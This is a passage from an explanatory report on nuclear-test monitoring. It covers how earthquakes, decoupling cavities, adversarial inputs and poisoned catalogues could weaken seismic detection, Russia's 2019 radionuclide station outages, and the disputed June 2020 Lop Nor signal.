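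Mines that produce large signals are also among the best-studied places on Earth, so monitors can compare a new blast with hundreds of earlier ones, and a classifier has many labelled examples to learn from. Surface blasts make infrasound that a deep explosion doesn't, so a strong seismic signal with weak infrasound would look odd. However, a model that only chooses between "blast" and "earthquake" wouldn't help, because "blast" would be correct even if a mine blast were hiding a nuclear test.

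### Explosions inserted into earthquakes

The National Research Council listed hiding a test in an earthquake among the unsuccessful proposals. It argued that analysts could separate the two signals by frequency, by the direction the waves came from, or by looking at the stations nearest the explosion. Earthquakes are also unpredictable, so a state might wait years with a device in the ground and then have very little time to act.

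Joshua Carmichael and two other researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested the seismic part of this argument in *Signals of Explosions in Earthquakes* (Carmichael, Delbridge and Alfaro-Diaz, 2025). They used a correlation detector, the kind of program that Schaff, Kim and Richards had used to search for a North Korean test. It has a threshold and a template, which is the recording of a known event, but it is not a neural network and has no training phase.

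At each position in the new data, the program multiplies the two recordings sample by sample, adds up the products and divides by the overall strength of both. An identical signal gives 1, and unrelated shaking gives something close to 0. If the data contain the template's signal with strength S and unrelated motion with strength N, the match is about

S / √(S² + N²)

With S = 20 and N = 100, the match is 0.20, even though the signal is far too weak to see by eye. If an earthquake raises N to 400, the match drops to 0.05. In the North Korean search, the match rose as high as 0.07 on days without a detection, so the search would have missed a real signal at 0.05.

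Very few recordings contain both an explosion and an earthquake, so the team made its own. They used real recordings of Nevada explosions from NVAR, an IMS seismic array, rather than simulations because, as Carmichael put it, there were "too many unknowns" in the high-frequency signals of small explosions. They scaled the recordings down to imitate smaller explosions and added them to the array's data from two one-month periods in 2019. Some copies overlapped with real earthquake signals, while others went into stretches with no known earthquakes, as a baseline. The detector then searched the combined data.

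The team did the same with natural events that repeat, such as the many similar small shocks in an earthquake swarm. These are the detection rates in the Seismological Society of America's *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* (2025):

| Signal | Without interference | Overlapping with earthquake signals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buried explosion of 1.7 tons | 97% | 37% |
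| Repeating natural event | 92% | 16% |

The share of explosions missed therefore rose from 3% to 63%. The overlapping earthquakes occurred within 100 seconds of the explosion and about 250 km from it.

Carmichael concluded from the swarm result that seismologists may be "largely undercounting" small earthquakes in swarms and aftershock sequences. If so, some machine-learning training data labelled as a single earthquake, or as noise, also contain uncatalogued events.

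### How far the result carries over to a secret test

The experiment shows that an earthquake can sometimes hide an explosion from a good detector. But the explosion's yield was only 1.7 tons, about a three-hundredth of the 500 tons that the IMS can detect anywhere in the world. If wave strength is proportional to yield, a 500-ton explosion at the same place would have sent out waves about 300 times as strong, and the same earthquakes would have been much less likely to hide them.

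It also involved only one array, so the National Research Council's point about the stations nearest the explosion still applies. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Can earthquakes hide underground explosions?* (2025), a test could be hidden this way only if the explosion were so small that just one array could detect it and no radioactive material leaked out. The Seismological Society of America likewise thought an earthquake alone was unlikely to hide an explosion completely, because monitors have other evidence.

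The experiment made detection easier than it would be at a new site, because the template and the hidden signal came from the same recordings and matched perfectly apart from the interference. A new site would have no such template, and the detection rate could be well below 97% even without an earthquake.

In a 2026 comment on the paper, Richards objected to the size of the explosions and argued that an earthquake and an explosion were unlikely to coincide. According to Richards's *Curriculum Vitae*, the seismologist had drafted the monitoring chapter of a 2002 academy report and belonged to the subcommittee appointed to update it. Richards had therefore helped prepare the assessment that the Los Alamos team was questioning.

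In their reply, Carmichael, Delbridge and Alfaro-Diaz did not address the first objection, because their article had attached no significance to the explosion's size from a tester's point of view. They answered the second by distinguishing two probabilities:

P(coincidence and miss) = P(coincidence) × P(miss, given coincidence)

Their article had measured only the last term. They agreed that the probability on the left appears to be small.

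Suppose, for illustration, that one suitable earthquake a day occurs in the region, and that it interferes if it happens up to 100 seconds before or after the explosion. An explosion at a random time would have a 0.23% chance of falling in that window. Since the detector would miss 63% of the explosions that did, the chance of a miss during an overlap would be 0.15%, or about one explosion in 700. The detector would miss 3% of explosions even without an earthquake, so chance overlaps would add very little.

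A state could try to time its test to overlap with an earthquake, but it would then face the problem that the National Research Council raised in 2012, since nobody can predict an earthquake to within minutes. Both sides seem to be right, because an earthquake can badly weaken a sensitive detector, but a state would find it hard to rely on that.

### Out of the classifier's reach

Since a classifier receives only events that other software has detected, the chance of catching a test is

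P(caught) = P(detected) × P(classified correctly, given detection)

At the 97% detection rate, a classifier that recognises 95% of detected explosions would identify 92% of all explosions. At the 37% rate it would identify 35%, and even a perfect classifier would identify only 37%. Published accuracy figures don't count undetected explosions, because the test sets consist of signals that someone has already found. Some training sets, including Barama and Williams's, also exclude weak signals.

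If the software does detect something, it may detect only the earthquake. In the earlier table of P/S ratios, the large earthquake has a P wave of 150 and an S wave of 600, while the small explosion has 40 and 20. Combining the two events by energy raises the P wave to 155 and leaves the S wave at 600, so the ratio rises only from 0.25 to 0.26. A classifier would correctly identify the earthquake but miss the explosion.

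Decoupling can also make a signal unlike anything in the training data, because a cavity weakens low frequencies more than high ones. For a fully decoupled 10-kiloton explosion, one calculation in the 2012 review gives a reduction by a factor of about 70 at low frequencies but only 15 at 10 hertz. Compared with the coupled tests in the archives, the high frequencies would be almost five times as strong relative to the low ones. A network that had learned the balance typical of coupled tests might label this explosion an earthquake, possibly with a high score.

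Template detectors have a similar weakness. *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (2017) describes how recordings of North Korea's nuclear tests, used as templates, found five small aftershocks. An aftershock was a more sensitive template for finding another aftershock. The detector works best on events that resemble its template, so a muffled explosion might match a template from a coupled one less well. A match with a nuclear test also doesn't prove that the new event was a test, since these templates matched aftershocks.

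Training networks on artificial mixtures like those from Los Alamos might well help with overlapping signals. But every example would still contain waves from an old explosion that was not muffled by a cavity. The 2026 tunnel explosion in Nevada has only begun to supply the missing data.

### Nearer stations and other evidence

The simplest way to counter both methods is to put stations closer to the places of concern. Closer stations record stronger waves and also receive the high frequencies that a cavity muffles least and that fade fastest with distance. According to the National Research Council, a station in northeast China recorded chemical explosions of only one or two tons from about 300 km away. A fully decoupled one-kiloton test would look about ten times as large. Lay told Science News that the closest stations would still detect a muffled explosion. He also said that monitors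 have calibrated the old test sites so well that they could pick up far less than a kiloton there. But if only one or two stations detected an event, analysts would have little data for deciding what it was.

Nearby stations also help with masking. Suppose that an explosion and an earthquake happen at the same moment, 250 km apart, with P waves travelling at 6 km a second and S waves at 3.5. This is when the waves would reach two stations on the line through both events:

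| Station | Explosion's P and S waves | Earthquake's P and S waves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 km from the explosion, 350 km from the earthquake | 17 and 29 seconds | 58 and 100 seconds |
| 350 km from the explosion, 100 km from the earthquake | 58 and 100 seconds | 17 and 29 seconds |

The first station records the explosion's whole signal before the earthquake's waves arrive. At the second, the explosion's P wave arrives as the earthquake's waves are fading. Different timing would change how the signals overlap at each station, but an earthquake is unlikely to hide the explosion equally well from stations in several directions.

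An array of seismic sensors can separate signals by direction. If 16 sensors record the same wave, aligning and adding their recordings makes the wave 16 times as strong but unrelated noise only four times as strong. Waves from an earthquake in another direction reach the sensors with different delays, so they partly cancel when the recordings are added. But the Los Alamos detector used all of an array's sensors together and still missed most explosions whose signals overlapped with an earthquake's.

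Software can also build its own templates. *Examining Seismicity Surrounding the PE1-A Chemical Explosion With a Dynamic Correlation Processor* (Pyle and Aguiar, 2025) describes a set of correlation detectors that adds a new template when it detects an unfamiliar signal. This reduces the dependence on templates from old explosions, but someone still has to identify the new events.

A cavity or an earthquake conceals only the shaking, so other sensors may still detect the test. *Uncertainty in the Predictive Capability of Detectors that Process Waveforms from Explosions* (2019) describes combining several kinds of evidence, such as seismic waves and radioactive gas, at every step from detection to identification. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) adds intercepted conversations, photographs of equipment before workers install it, and aircraft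 that sample the air near a suspected site.

Once the treaty is in force, inspectors on the ground could also look for the cavity itself. They can detect a hollow space from the surface by measuring changes in gravity or electrical resistance, or by creating vibrations and recording them with rows of seismometers. The CTBTO planned to try out such instruments in its 2026 exercise in Namibia.

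## Could a state mislead the software or withhold its data?

Decoupling and masking weaken or hide a signal before it reaches a sensor. A state could also try to fool the software that analyses the signal, or stop the data from reaching Vienna. Researchers have often fooled neural networks in experiments, but nobody appears to have published an attack on a model built for nuclear-test monitoring. Withholding data is the more practical concern. In August 2019, five Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data within days of an accident that released radioactivity.

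A state controls what happens on its own territory, and often the monitoring stations there too. According to *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (Bushuev and Lasica, 2019), the CTBTO pays for the radionuclide stations in Russia but the Defence Ministry runs them. A state also publishes earthquake catalogues and mining records, which researchers may use to label training data. It doesn't control the rock between an explosion and a distant sensor, the stations in other countries or other governments' satellites. It might be able to alter a digital recording made at home, but it can affect one made abroad only by changing the waves or gases that arrive there.

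### How tiny changes add up

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and deliberately so that a model misclassifies it. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) gives the usual formal definition. If a model f correctly gives the input x the label y, then x + δ is an adversarial example when

f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the change, ‖δ‖ is its size, and ε is the largest size allowed, usually too small for a person to notice.

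A very simple classifier shows how such a small change can matter. Suppose that it takes 2,000 inputs, about as many as a 50-second recording with 40 samples a second. It multiplies each input by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and calls the event an explosion if the total is above zero. An explosion scores 0.5. Now someone who knows the weights shifts every input by 0.05 in whichever direction lowers the score. Each shift changes the score by only 0.0005, but together they change it by

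2,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 1

The score drops to −0.5, and the classifier calls the explosion an earthquake. If the same shifts had random directions, they would mostly cancel out, and the score would typically change by only about 0.02 (0.0005 × √2,000). A model can therefore be accurate despite ordinary noise and still fail when someone chooses a change of the same size. Deep networks are nonlinear but often respond almost linearly to small changes, so they have the same weakness.

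Wang (2024) tested how deliberate changes and random noise affect a network that detects signals, though not seismic ones. Deliberate changes with less than 3% of the signal's energy reduced the share of signals the network detected by 24.7%, while random noise of the same strength did much less harm. Energy depends on the square of the amplitude, so 3% of the energy means about 17% of the amplitude, which is not tiny. Wang also assumed that the attacker knew everything about the network, which is the easiest case for an attack. But keeping a model secret may not be enough to protect it. *Ten Years after ImageNet* (2022) reports that adversarial examples made for one model can also fool others that the attacker has never seen.

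### Why a wave is harder to alter than a file

Most of this research assumes that the attacker can edit the input directly. *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals* (Bassett, Van Dellen and Austin, 2024) calls this logical access. An attacker with only physical access has to change the sensor's surroundings, and the change reaches the sensor through natural physical processes. A state trying to fool a foreign seismic station would have only physical access.

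Bassett and colleagues showed in a simulation that physical access can be enough to mislead the software. A detector in open water listened for a submarine using one of three neural networks, each at least 95% accurate. When a second source added a carefully calculated sound, accuracy fell to almost zero, even though the added sound was in many cases much weaker than the submarine's. But the team knew everything about the network and the water, there was no seabed or surface to reflect the sound, and there was only one detector.

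How waves travel through the Earth is much harder to calculate, so Carmichael's team at Los Alamos worked with real recordings of explosions. A state trying to design a misleading wave would have the same difficulty, and would also need the deception to work at many stations at once.

The simple classifier above shows roughly how much the extra stations help. Suppose ten stations each use it and an agency averages their scores. The state's change lowers the score by 1 at the station it was designed for. Rock delays and filters the added wave differently on its way to the other nine, so its shifts no longer line up with the weights and act like random noise. The average score falls by only about 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.4, and the event still counts as an explosion. Sensors a few kilometres apart in one array would give less protection, because they receive nearly the same wave.

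Suvi Heinonen, director of the Institute of Seismology at the University of Helsinki, calls seismic monitoring "nearly impossible to spoof or jam" in *Seismology improves situational awareness*. This is reasonable for a large explosion that many stations record, but less reassuring for a faint event that only one or two detect. Her claim also concerns the recordings rather than the models that classify them.

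There is little research on attacks against seismic models. A 2020 conference abstract, *Towards robust, reliable earthquake detection with deep neural networks*, describes using adversarial inputs to reveal "limitations and potential vulnerabilities" in published earthquake detectors, but gives no figures. Researchers have paid little attention even to how such detectors cope with missing channels or higher noise, according to *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026), and those problems occur without an attacker.

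The lack of a published attack on a nuclear-test model is therefore weak evidence that these models are safe. For now, an attacker would gain little by fooling one, because the CTBTO uses machine learning mainly to group signals into events, and analysts review the results. The risk would grow if an agency let a neural network discard events without human review.

Developers can defend the software by including adversarial examples in the training data, filtering small changes out of the input or using a separate program to flag unusual inputs. None of these is a complete solution. *Testing the limits* tried several attacks on five image-recognition networks and found that their vulnerability varied. It calls the problem an open challenge.

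US weapons laboratories and the agency that runs them have considered the wider problem of models that fail in real use. The *Report on Next-Gen AI for Proliferation Detection Workshop* (Borders, Glenski and colleagues, 2021) lists robust models as a research priority and warns that models built from data alone, without expert knowledge, will lead to "spectacular failures in the wild". Physical measurements such as the P/S ratio might also help against deliberate changes to the data, because an attacker would have to alter the strength of whole waves instead of making thousands of tiny changes.

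### Altered and fabricated satellite images

Image-recognition models are a likely target because each image supplies so many inputs. A satellite image with a million pixels supplies 500 times as many as the recording above. With the same weights, shifting each pixel by only 0.0001 would change the score by 1. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* confirms that changes too slight to see can fool well-trained models for satellite images.

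Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of altered images that a model gets wrong. A high rate on edited files doesn't mean that a state could fool software that analyzes a foreign satellite's images. The satellite sends its pictures to its operator, so the state would have to break into the operator's computers to change the pixels. Otherwise it can only change what the camera sees on the ground, where sunlight, haze and viewing angle differ from one picture to the next. Hiding equipment from a satellite is ordinary camouflage, which works on human analysts as well as software.

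Someone could also fabricate a satellite image without access to anyone's satellite. They could show a nonexistent tunnel entrance, or present an old photograph as new, to support a false accusation or denial. Generative AI has made convincing fakes much easier to produce. An analyst can ask the satellite's operator for the original, or compare the image with one that another satellite took the same week. Faking an image also doesn't add matching seismic waves to the records of stations in other countries. A fake is most dangerous when people share it before anyone has checked it, or when there is no other evidence.

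### False training data

Data poisoning means adding false examples to the training data so that the model performs badly or has a particular bias. A state could attempt this through the catalogues it publishes, for example by listing explosions as earthquakes.

Such false labels could be hard to notice. Suppose a training set contains 100,000 events, including 500 from one country, which has labelled 50 of them falsely. Only 0.05% of all the labels are false, so the model's overall accuracy would barely change, but 10% of that country's labels are false, and the model would be most likely to miss a test there. If the holdout set comes from the same catalogue, it contains similar false labels, and the model is scored as correct when it reproduces them.

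Fisk and colleagues planted wrong labels to imitate honest mistakes and found that even a few can make a method miss many more blasts. Deliberately wrong labels would do the same harm.

Foreign stations offer some protection because they record the same events, and researchers can use their data to check whether a supposed earthquake looks like one. The IDC's analysts also review events instead of copying a national catalogue, so models trained on their bulletins are less exposed. No case of a state poisoning test-monitoring data seems to be publicly known.

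### Five stations fall silent

There is a documented case of missing data. On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a military test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of the state nuclear company Rosatom. Radiation in parts of the nearby city of Severodvinsk briefly rose 16-fold. According to *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019), outside analysts concluded that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and a Kremlin spokesman appeared to confirm this two weeks later.

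The accident was not a nuclear test, so the treaty didn't cover it. But it released radioactive particles of the kind that IMS stations collect, and their composition could have revealed something about the engine. By 13 August only two of Russia's seven radionuclide stations were still sending data.

Lassina Zerbo, who headed the CTBTO at the time, published a simulation of where the wind would carry the particles. The table compares it with the outages, using times and dates from the University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)* and from Webb:

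| Station | Simulated arrival of the plume (universal time) | Stopped sending data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dubna | 10 August, 12:00 | 10 August |
| Kirov | 11 August, 12:00 | 10 August |
| Zalesovo | 13 August, 18:00 | 13 August |
| Bilibino | Outside the simulated map | 13 August |
| Peleduy | – | By 13 August |

Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov then said that sending the data was voluntary and that the accident was none of the organisation's business. By 20 August, Peleduy and Bilibino were back online and sending the missing data. Zerbo praised the "excellent cooperation" of the Russian operators, according to The Moscow Times' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019). Both stations had evidently kept recording, but they were thousands of kilometres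 from the accident, so their data mattered less than data from Dubna and Kirov.

Many outside experts did not believe that the stations had failed by coincidence. Daryl Kimball, the head of the Arms Control Association, thought that Russia probably wanted to hide technical details of the missile's engine. Pollack (2019) reports in *Guest Post* that Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, a scientist at the Middlebury Institute in California, calculated that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to fail independently within days of each other.

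A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose that each station fails twice a year at random. The chance that it fails in a given four-day period is then about 2.2%, and the chance that exactly five out of seven do is

21 × 0.022⁵ × 0.978² ≈ 1 in 10 million

where 21 is the number of ways to choose five stations out of seven. But this rules out only independent failures. One fault in a shared communications link could silence several stations at once, and that is roughly what Russia's explanation implied. The dates count against it, because the stations stopped at least three days apart, and three of them did so just before or around the time the plume was due. A deliberate shutdown seems much more likely, though the public evidence for it is circumstantial.

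### What the other stations showed

Russia could not hide the explosion itself. One seismic and three infrasound stations of the IMS recorded it. The Norwegian institute NORSAR found it in seismic data and in infrasound from Bardufoss in northern Norway. NORSAR's *New data sheds further light on description of incidents reported in North-Russia* concludes from the seismic signal that the explosion happened on the ground or in contact with it, for example on water.

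The Norwegian data also produced a probable false alarm. NORSAR initially reported a second explosion, two hours after the first, and thought it was the likely source of the radiation. Radiation levels in Severodvinsk peaked about an hour after the second signal, so the timing seemed to fit. But the sound came from a direction one or two degrees away from the first explosion. A single infrasound station can measure a sound's direction but not its distance, so a blast at a mine in Finland could look like one on the White Sea. NORSAR later said mining might explain the signal, according to The Moscow Times' *Norway Nuclear Monitor Backtracks on Theory of Second Russia Blast* (2019).

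Other countries' stations could not replace the missing radionuclide data. NORSAR's station on Spitsbergen was upwind of the accident. In the simulation, the plume first reached a station outside Russia on 18 August, at Ulaanbaatar in Mongolia. By then, much of the information would have been lost to radioactive decay. Strontium-91, one of the substances released, has a half-life of less than ten hours. About 2% of it would have remained when the plume reached Dubna, but only about one atom in 30 million when the plume reached Ulaanbaatar.

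The clearest evidence of what had exploded came from Russia's own weather service, which reported finding strontium-91, barium-139, barium-140 and lanthanum-140 in Severodvinsk. These isotopes pointed to nuclear fission but were not enough to work out the engine's design.

If a state withheld radionuclide data after a secret test, foreign stations might still show when and where an explosion took place, but not that it was nuclear. To establish that, other governments would have to rely on gas that crossed the border, samples collected by aircraft, or intelligence.

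### What signed data can and can't prove

The IMS uses digital signatures to help assure other countries that a government running a monitoring station hasn't edited the recordings. Equipment at the station calculates a short number called a hash from each block of data and combines it with a secret key to produce a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature matches the data. If someone changes a single sample from 105 to 106, the hash changes completely and the check fails.

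In *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, Crawford and Chadwick describe how an unnamed monitoring organisation built such a system for countries that did not trust each other. It signed the data when they were recorded, as close to the sensor as possible, to leave little opportunity to alter them. It also required several people to approve each station's key, so that no single person could issue a false one. People who handle such keys need training, and in 2022 the CTBTO ran an online course for those at IMS stations.

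A signature proves that the data have not changed since the equipment signed them, but not that the sensor was measuring the real ground or air. In *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, written when the IMS was still a proposal, Draelos therefore also recommended protecting the sensors from tampering and storing recent data for a short time. Stored data can fill a gap after an outage, and the signatures let the IDC check data that arrive late, but they can't stop a government from withholding data.

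The main protection against withheld data is overlapping coverage. *Putting the CTBT into practice* (Coxhead and Jepsen, 2009) points out that several IMS stations, usually in different countries, would detect most events of interest. Governments can add data from their own seismic networks and satellites.

Overlapping station coverage protects against withheld data best when the test is large. If ten primary seismic stations detect an explosion and the state switches off the two on its territory, eight remain. If only four stations detect a smaller one, switching off two leaves only two, and the IDC's reviewed bulletin requires at least three.

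### Outages and locations as clues

Detection software also relies on an assumption about why a station is offline. In the model that Cohen and colleagues built to remove phantom events, an inactive station counts neither for nor against an event, because they assume that outages are unrelated to what is happening in the ground. That is reasonable for outages caused by storms or broken equipment, but it would be wrong if a state switched off a station to hide a test.

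An outage could then be evidence of a test. Suppose a state hiding a test would switch off a nearby station half the time, and the station is otherwise offline 12% of the time, like the average primary station in 2024. An outage would be about four times as likely during a hidden test as on an ordinary day (0.5 / 0.12). That is weak evidence, and a program that treated every outage as suspicious would raise many false alarms. The evidence is stronger when several stations fail in a pattern, as in 2019. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher at the Middlebury Institute, wrote at the time that "making guilty parties act guilty is an under-appreciated aspect of verification".

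Cohen and colleagues did guard against another kind of manipulation. An event's location can help predict whether it is real, since some regions produce many more phantoms than others. But they left location out of the final classifier because a violator could exploit a rule based on it.

Suppose a real event is 50 times as likely as a phantom to produce a certain set of signals. Across the whole automatic list, where about 42% of events are real, an event with those signals would have a 97% chance of being real. In a region where only 1% of the listed events are real, the chance would be 34%, and a filter might delete the event. A state that knew this could test where the software was most likely to discard the evidence.

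The classifier still uses location indirectly, to calculate which stations should have detected an event and how strongly. A violator can't exploit this calculation as easily, because it depends on how waves travel through the Earth, not on how many real events a region has had.

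## What did the dispute over June 2020 at Lop Nor show?

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide it. Most of the public argument since then has been about one faint signal recorded at a seismic station in Kazakhstan. The signal was too weak to establish where the event happened or what caused it, and nobody has published other evidence that settles the question.

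### Two accusations and two replies

*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the test ban. US officials had voiced suspicions about Lop Nor, China's test site, since 2019. But the defence news site TWZ pointed out that the State Department's arms control compliance report of April 2025 did not mention any such tests.

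Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, responded the same day to reports of tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. He said in CTBTO (2026) that the IMS had detected no event that looked like a nuclear test at that time, and that more detailed analyses had not changed this. Five days later China's ambassador in Vienna cited Floyd's statement to rebut the accusation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). A ministry spokesman called the accusation a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests, which President Trump had announced in October 2025. NPR (2026) reported that Jeffrey Lewis, the arms control researcher who had commented on the Russian outages, checked public seismic data for the day and found no sign of a test near the site.

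Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave the first technical details on 17 February. He said that a station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at Lop Nor, about 720 km away. According to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), he said there was "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion".

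In a second statement that day, Floyd said the IMS had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 universal time (also CTBTO, 2026). Both were far below the network's threshold for identifying a test, which is equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT, so its data alone could not establish their cause.

Osugi found it unclear why Floyd mentioned these events only in the second statement. Floyd may have been answering a question about tests of hundreds of tonnes in the first statement and one about a particular minute in the second. The IDC's Reviewed Event Bulletin lists only one event from the region that day, at 10:38, so the two small ones had not qualified for it. The statements are therefore compatible, but China's ambassador was wrong to take the first as a refutation, because the IMS can't rule out an explosion so small. Floyd told reporters in April that his organisation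 was "way less confident" below 500 tonnes, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet.

Both governments kept to their positions, although Yeaw's wording became a little more cautious. Newsday reported that in Geneva on 23 February he spoke of "a probable explosion based upon comparisons between historic explosions and earthquakes". Two days later, when a reporter asked about the CTBTO's two small events, a Chinese spokeswoman again called the accusation groundless (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026*).

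### Why one station can't fix the place

NORSAR, the Norwegian institute that had also analysed the Kara Sea event, published its own assessment on 19 February. It found a small signal at 9:18 from the Lop Nor region, but only at the station in Kazakhstan, and said it could not determine the location precisely.

A single array can only estimate an event's direction and distance, and both estimates can be wrong. At 720 km, each degree of error in direction moves the estimated location sideways by about 13 km, and the shift grows with distance.

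Errors of several degrees are common even for strong signals. Mykkeltveit (1994) lists automatic measurements of a Chinese nuclear test at Lop Nor on 10 June 1994 from six arrays in Europe. The measured directions differed from the expected ones by 0.9 to 16.9 degrees. The array with the clearest signal, almost 900 times as strong as the background, was off by six degrees, which at 720 km would be an error of 75 km. Waves from thousands of kilometres away arrive from steeply below, which makes their direction harder to measure. Makanchi may well have done better for that reason, although its signal was far weaker.

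The distance is estimated from the delay between the P and S waves, which grows by about 0.09 seconds per kilometre in the Kara Sea case. At that rate, an analyst who marks the S wave three seconds too late puts the event about 33 km too far away. The start of the S wave is especially hard to find in a faint recording with weak S waves, so the weak S waves that make the signal look like an explosion also make its location less certain.

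The CTBTO's second statement gives approximate coordinates for both events, which are about 59 km apart. Osugi puts both well over 100 km from the test site. This conflicts with SWP's August 2026 paper, which places the source beneath the test site as though that were established. The coordinates don't show that the events happened away from the site, however, because the statement gives no margin of error and the true margin may be large.

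A larger event 80 minutes later, listed in the bulletin at 10:38 with a magnitude of 3.87, shows how much difference more stations make. EMSC, a European earthquake data centre, located it with 17 stations. Even so, the area that should contain the true location with 95% confidence extended up to 22 km from its centre. Depth was even harder to determine. The IDC lists the event at the surface and the US Geological Survey lists it at 10 km, but agencies often assign such round values when the recordings can't determine the depth.

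### Explosion or earthquake?

NORSAR did find one feature of an explosion in the signal, strong P waves relative to the S waves. Yeaw's comparison with past events may rest on the same feature. But NORSAR added that earthquakes can show this pattern too, particularly when only one good station recorded them. With several stations around the source, analysts could have averaged the P-to-S ratios. NORSAR concluded that it "cannot confirm or refute the allegation that a nuclear test took place".

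The experiments in the western United States give a rough idea of how strongly one station's P/S ratio can indicate an explosion. In the data that Kong, Walter and colleagues used in 2024, about 65% of explosion recordings and 10% of earthquake recordings had a ratio above 1, so a ratio above 1 multiplies the odds of an explosion by about 6.5. If an analyst had thought an explosion 10% likely before seeing the recording, this would raise the probability to 42%. That is a large increase, but it leaves a 58% chance that the event was something else, which is much more than "very little possibility".

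Those recordings came from within 250 km, and Makanchi is almost three times as far from Lop Nor, so the rock in between could distort the ratio more. The best correction is to compare the signal with known earthquakes and explosions from the same area, recorded at the same station, which may be what Yeaw meant by historic comparisons. However, the public accounts of his speeches don't include the number or size of the events the analysts used, or how often an earthquake looked like the June signal.

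*The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* provides a good example of such a comparison. It found that recordings of the earthquake, which occurred near the test site, resembled those of earlier earthquakes more than those of nuclear tests. But the earthquake had a magnitude of 4.8, so its waves were roughly 100 times as strong as those of the 2020 signal, and stations across central Asia recorded them.

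The explosions available for comparison are even larger. *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe* (Dengler, 2026) gives magnitudes from 4.9 to 6.5 for China's ten documented tests at Lop Nor between 1990 and 1996. Even the weakest produced waves about 140 times as strong as the June signal. None of the tests is known to have been decoupled, so nobody outside government can say what signal a decoupled test at Lop Nor would produce at Makanchi.

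### From magnitude 2.75 to a yield

NORSAR estimated that the signal would correspond to an explosion of 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT. The range is wide because magnitude depends on the rock as well as the yield.

This estimate assumes that the explosive was packed tightly into the rock. The table shows the possible yields in tonnes if it was in a cavity instead, for several decoupling factors and with wave strength proportional to yield:

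| Estimate from the signal | No cavity | Factor 12 | Factor 20 | Factor 40 | Factor 70 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 (NORSAR, low) | 3 | 36 | 60 | 120 | 210 |
| 10 (US State Department) | 10 | 120 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| 15 (NORSAR, high) | 15 | 180 | 300 | 600 | 1,050 |

The same recording could therefore come from an explosion of anywhere from 3 to about 1,000 tonnes. The factor of 12 is at the low end of the estimates for the Soviet test at Azgir, and 70 is close to the result of the US Sterling test. Liang notes that the US National Research Council expected factors of only 20 to 40 in the kind of rock where China held its earlier tests.

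SWP uses this range to convert the State Department's 10 tons into 200 to 400 tons. It argues that this yield points to a nuclear explosion, since permitted experiments with chemical explosives are smaller. This reasoning is partly circular, because the yield is 200 tons or more only if the event was a decoupled explosion, which the signal doesn't show. Without that assumption the yield is about 10 tons, and a country can easily set off that much chemical explosive, as the United States did in Nevada in 2023 to improve its monitoring. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that China might similarly have wanted to learn what a decoupled explosion looks like in 2020.

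### Twelve seconds

Yeaw spoke of "a singular explosion", but the CTBTO counted two events, the second of which has received less attention. The two accounts would be consistent if, as SWP suggests, the first event was an explosion and the second was the collapse of the cavity it left.

A collapse after 12 seconds is possible, though the one after North Korea's 2017 test came eight and a half minutes after the explosion. A fully decoupled explosion should also leave the rock around the cavity largely undamaged, so such an early collapse would suggest that the muffling had not worked as intended. The true yield would then probably be lower than a high decoupling factor implies. Two small earthquakes in quick succession would also produce a pair of signals, and SWP goes further than NORSAR in stating that the double signal doesn't match natural earthquakes.

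The recordings may help determine whether both signals came from one cavity. If they did, they should have reached Makanchi from the same direction and with the same delay between P and S waves. The CTBTO's coordinates for the two signals are 59 km apart, which suggests a difference, but errors in measuring two very weak signals could account for all of it. A published analysis that compared the signals directly, with margins of error, would be more useful than another estimate of the yield.

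### A search with old recordings

Ivan Kitov, a co-author of the manual chapter on the CTBTO's methods, looked for events that the IDC's routine processing might have missed. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) uses waveform cross-correlation, the same kind of template matching that Schaff, Kim and Richards used in their North Korean search. Kitov estimates that the method can detect signals about ten times weaker than standard processing can.

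The region's catalogue shows why such a method is needed. The IDC has found more than 5,000 events in and around the area since 2003, but the list seems to be complete only down to about magnitude 4.0. An event of magnitude 2.75 is well below that.

Kitov used 76 known events as templates to search IMS data. The search covered three days, 21 to 23 June, because the time zone of the date in news reports was unclear. The program produced 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June. Only one, the magnitude 3.87 event, was in the IDC's bulletin, and Kitov considered it too strong to be mistaken for a possible test. Twenty of the 30 occurred between 6:00 and 15:00 universal time, which is daytime and evening in western China, and most were in places with a history of activity. Kitov took this as a hint that many were mine blasts or other industrial events.

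The paper doesn't single out an event at 9:18, so it neither confirms nor refutes the US claim. Analysts have not reviewed the 30 events either, and some may be false matches. The search also had two limitations that matter for this case:

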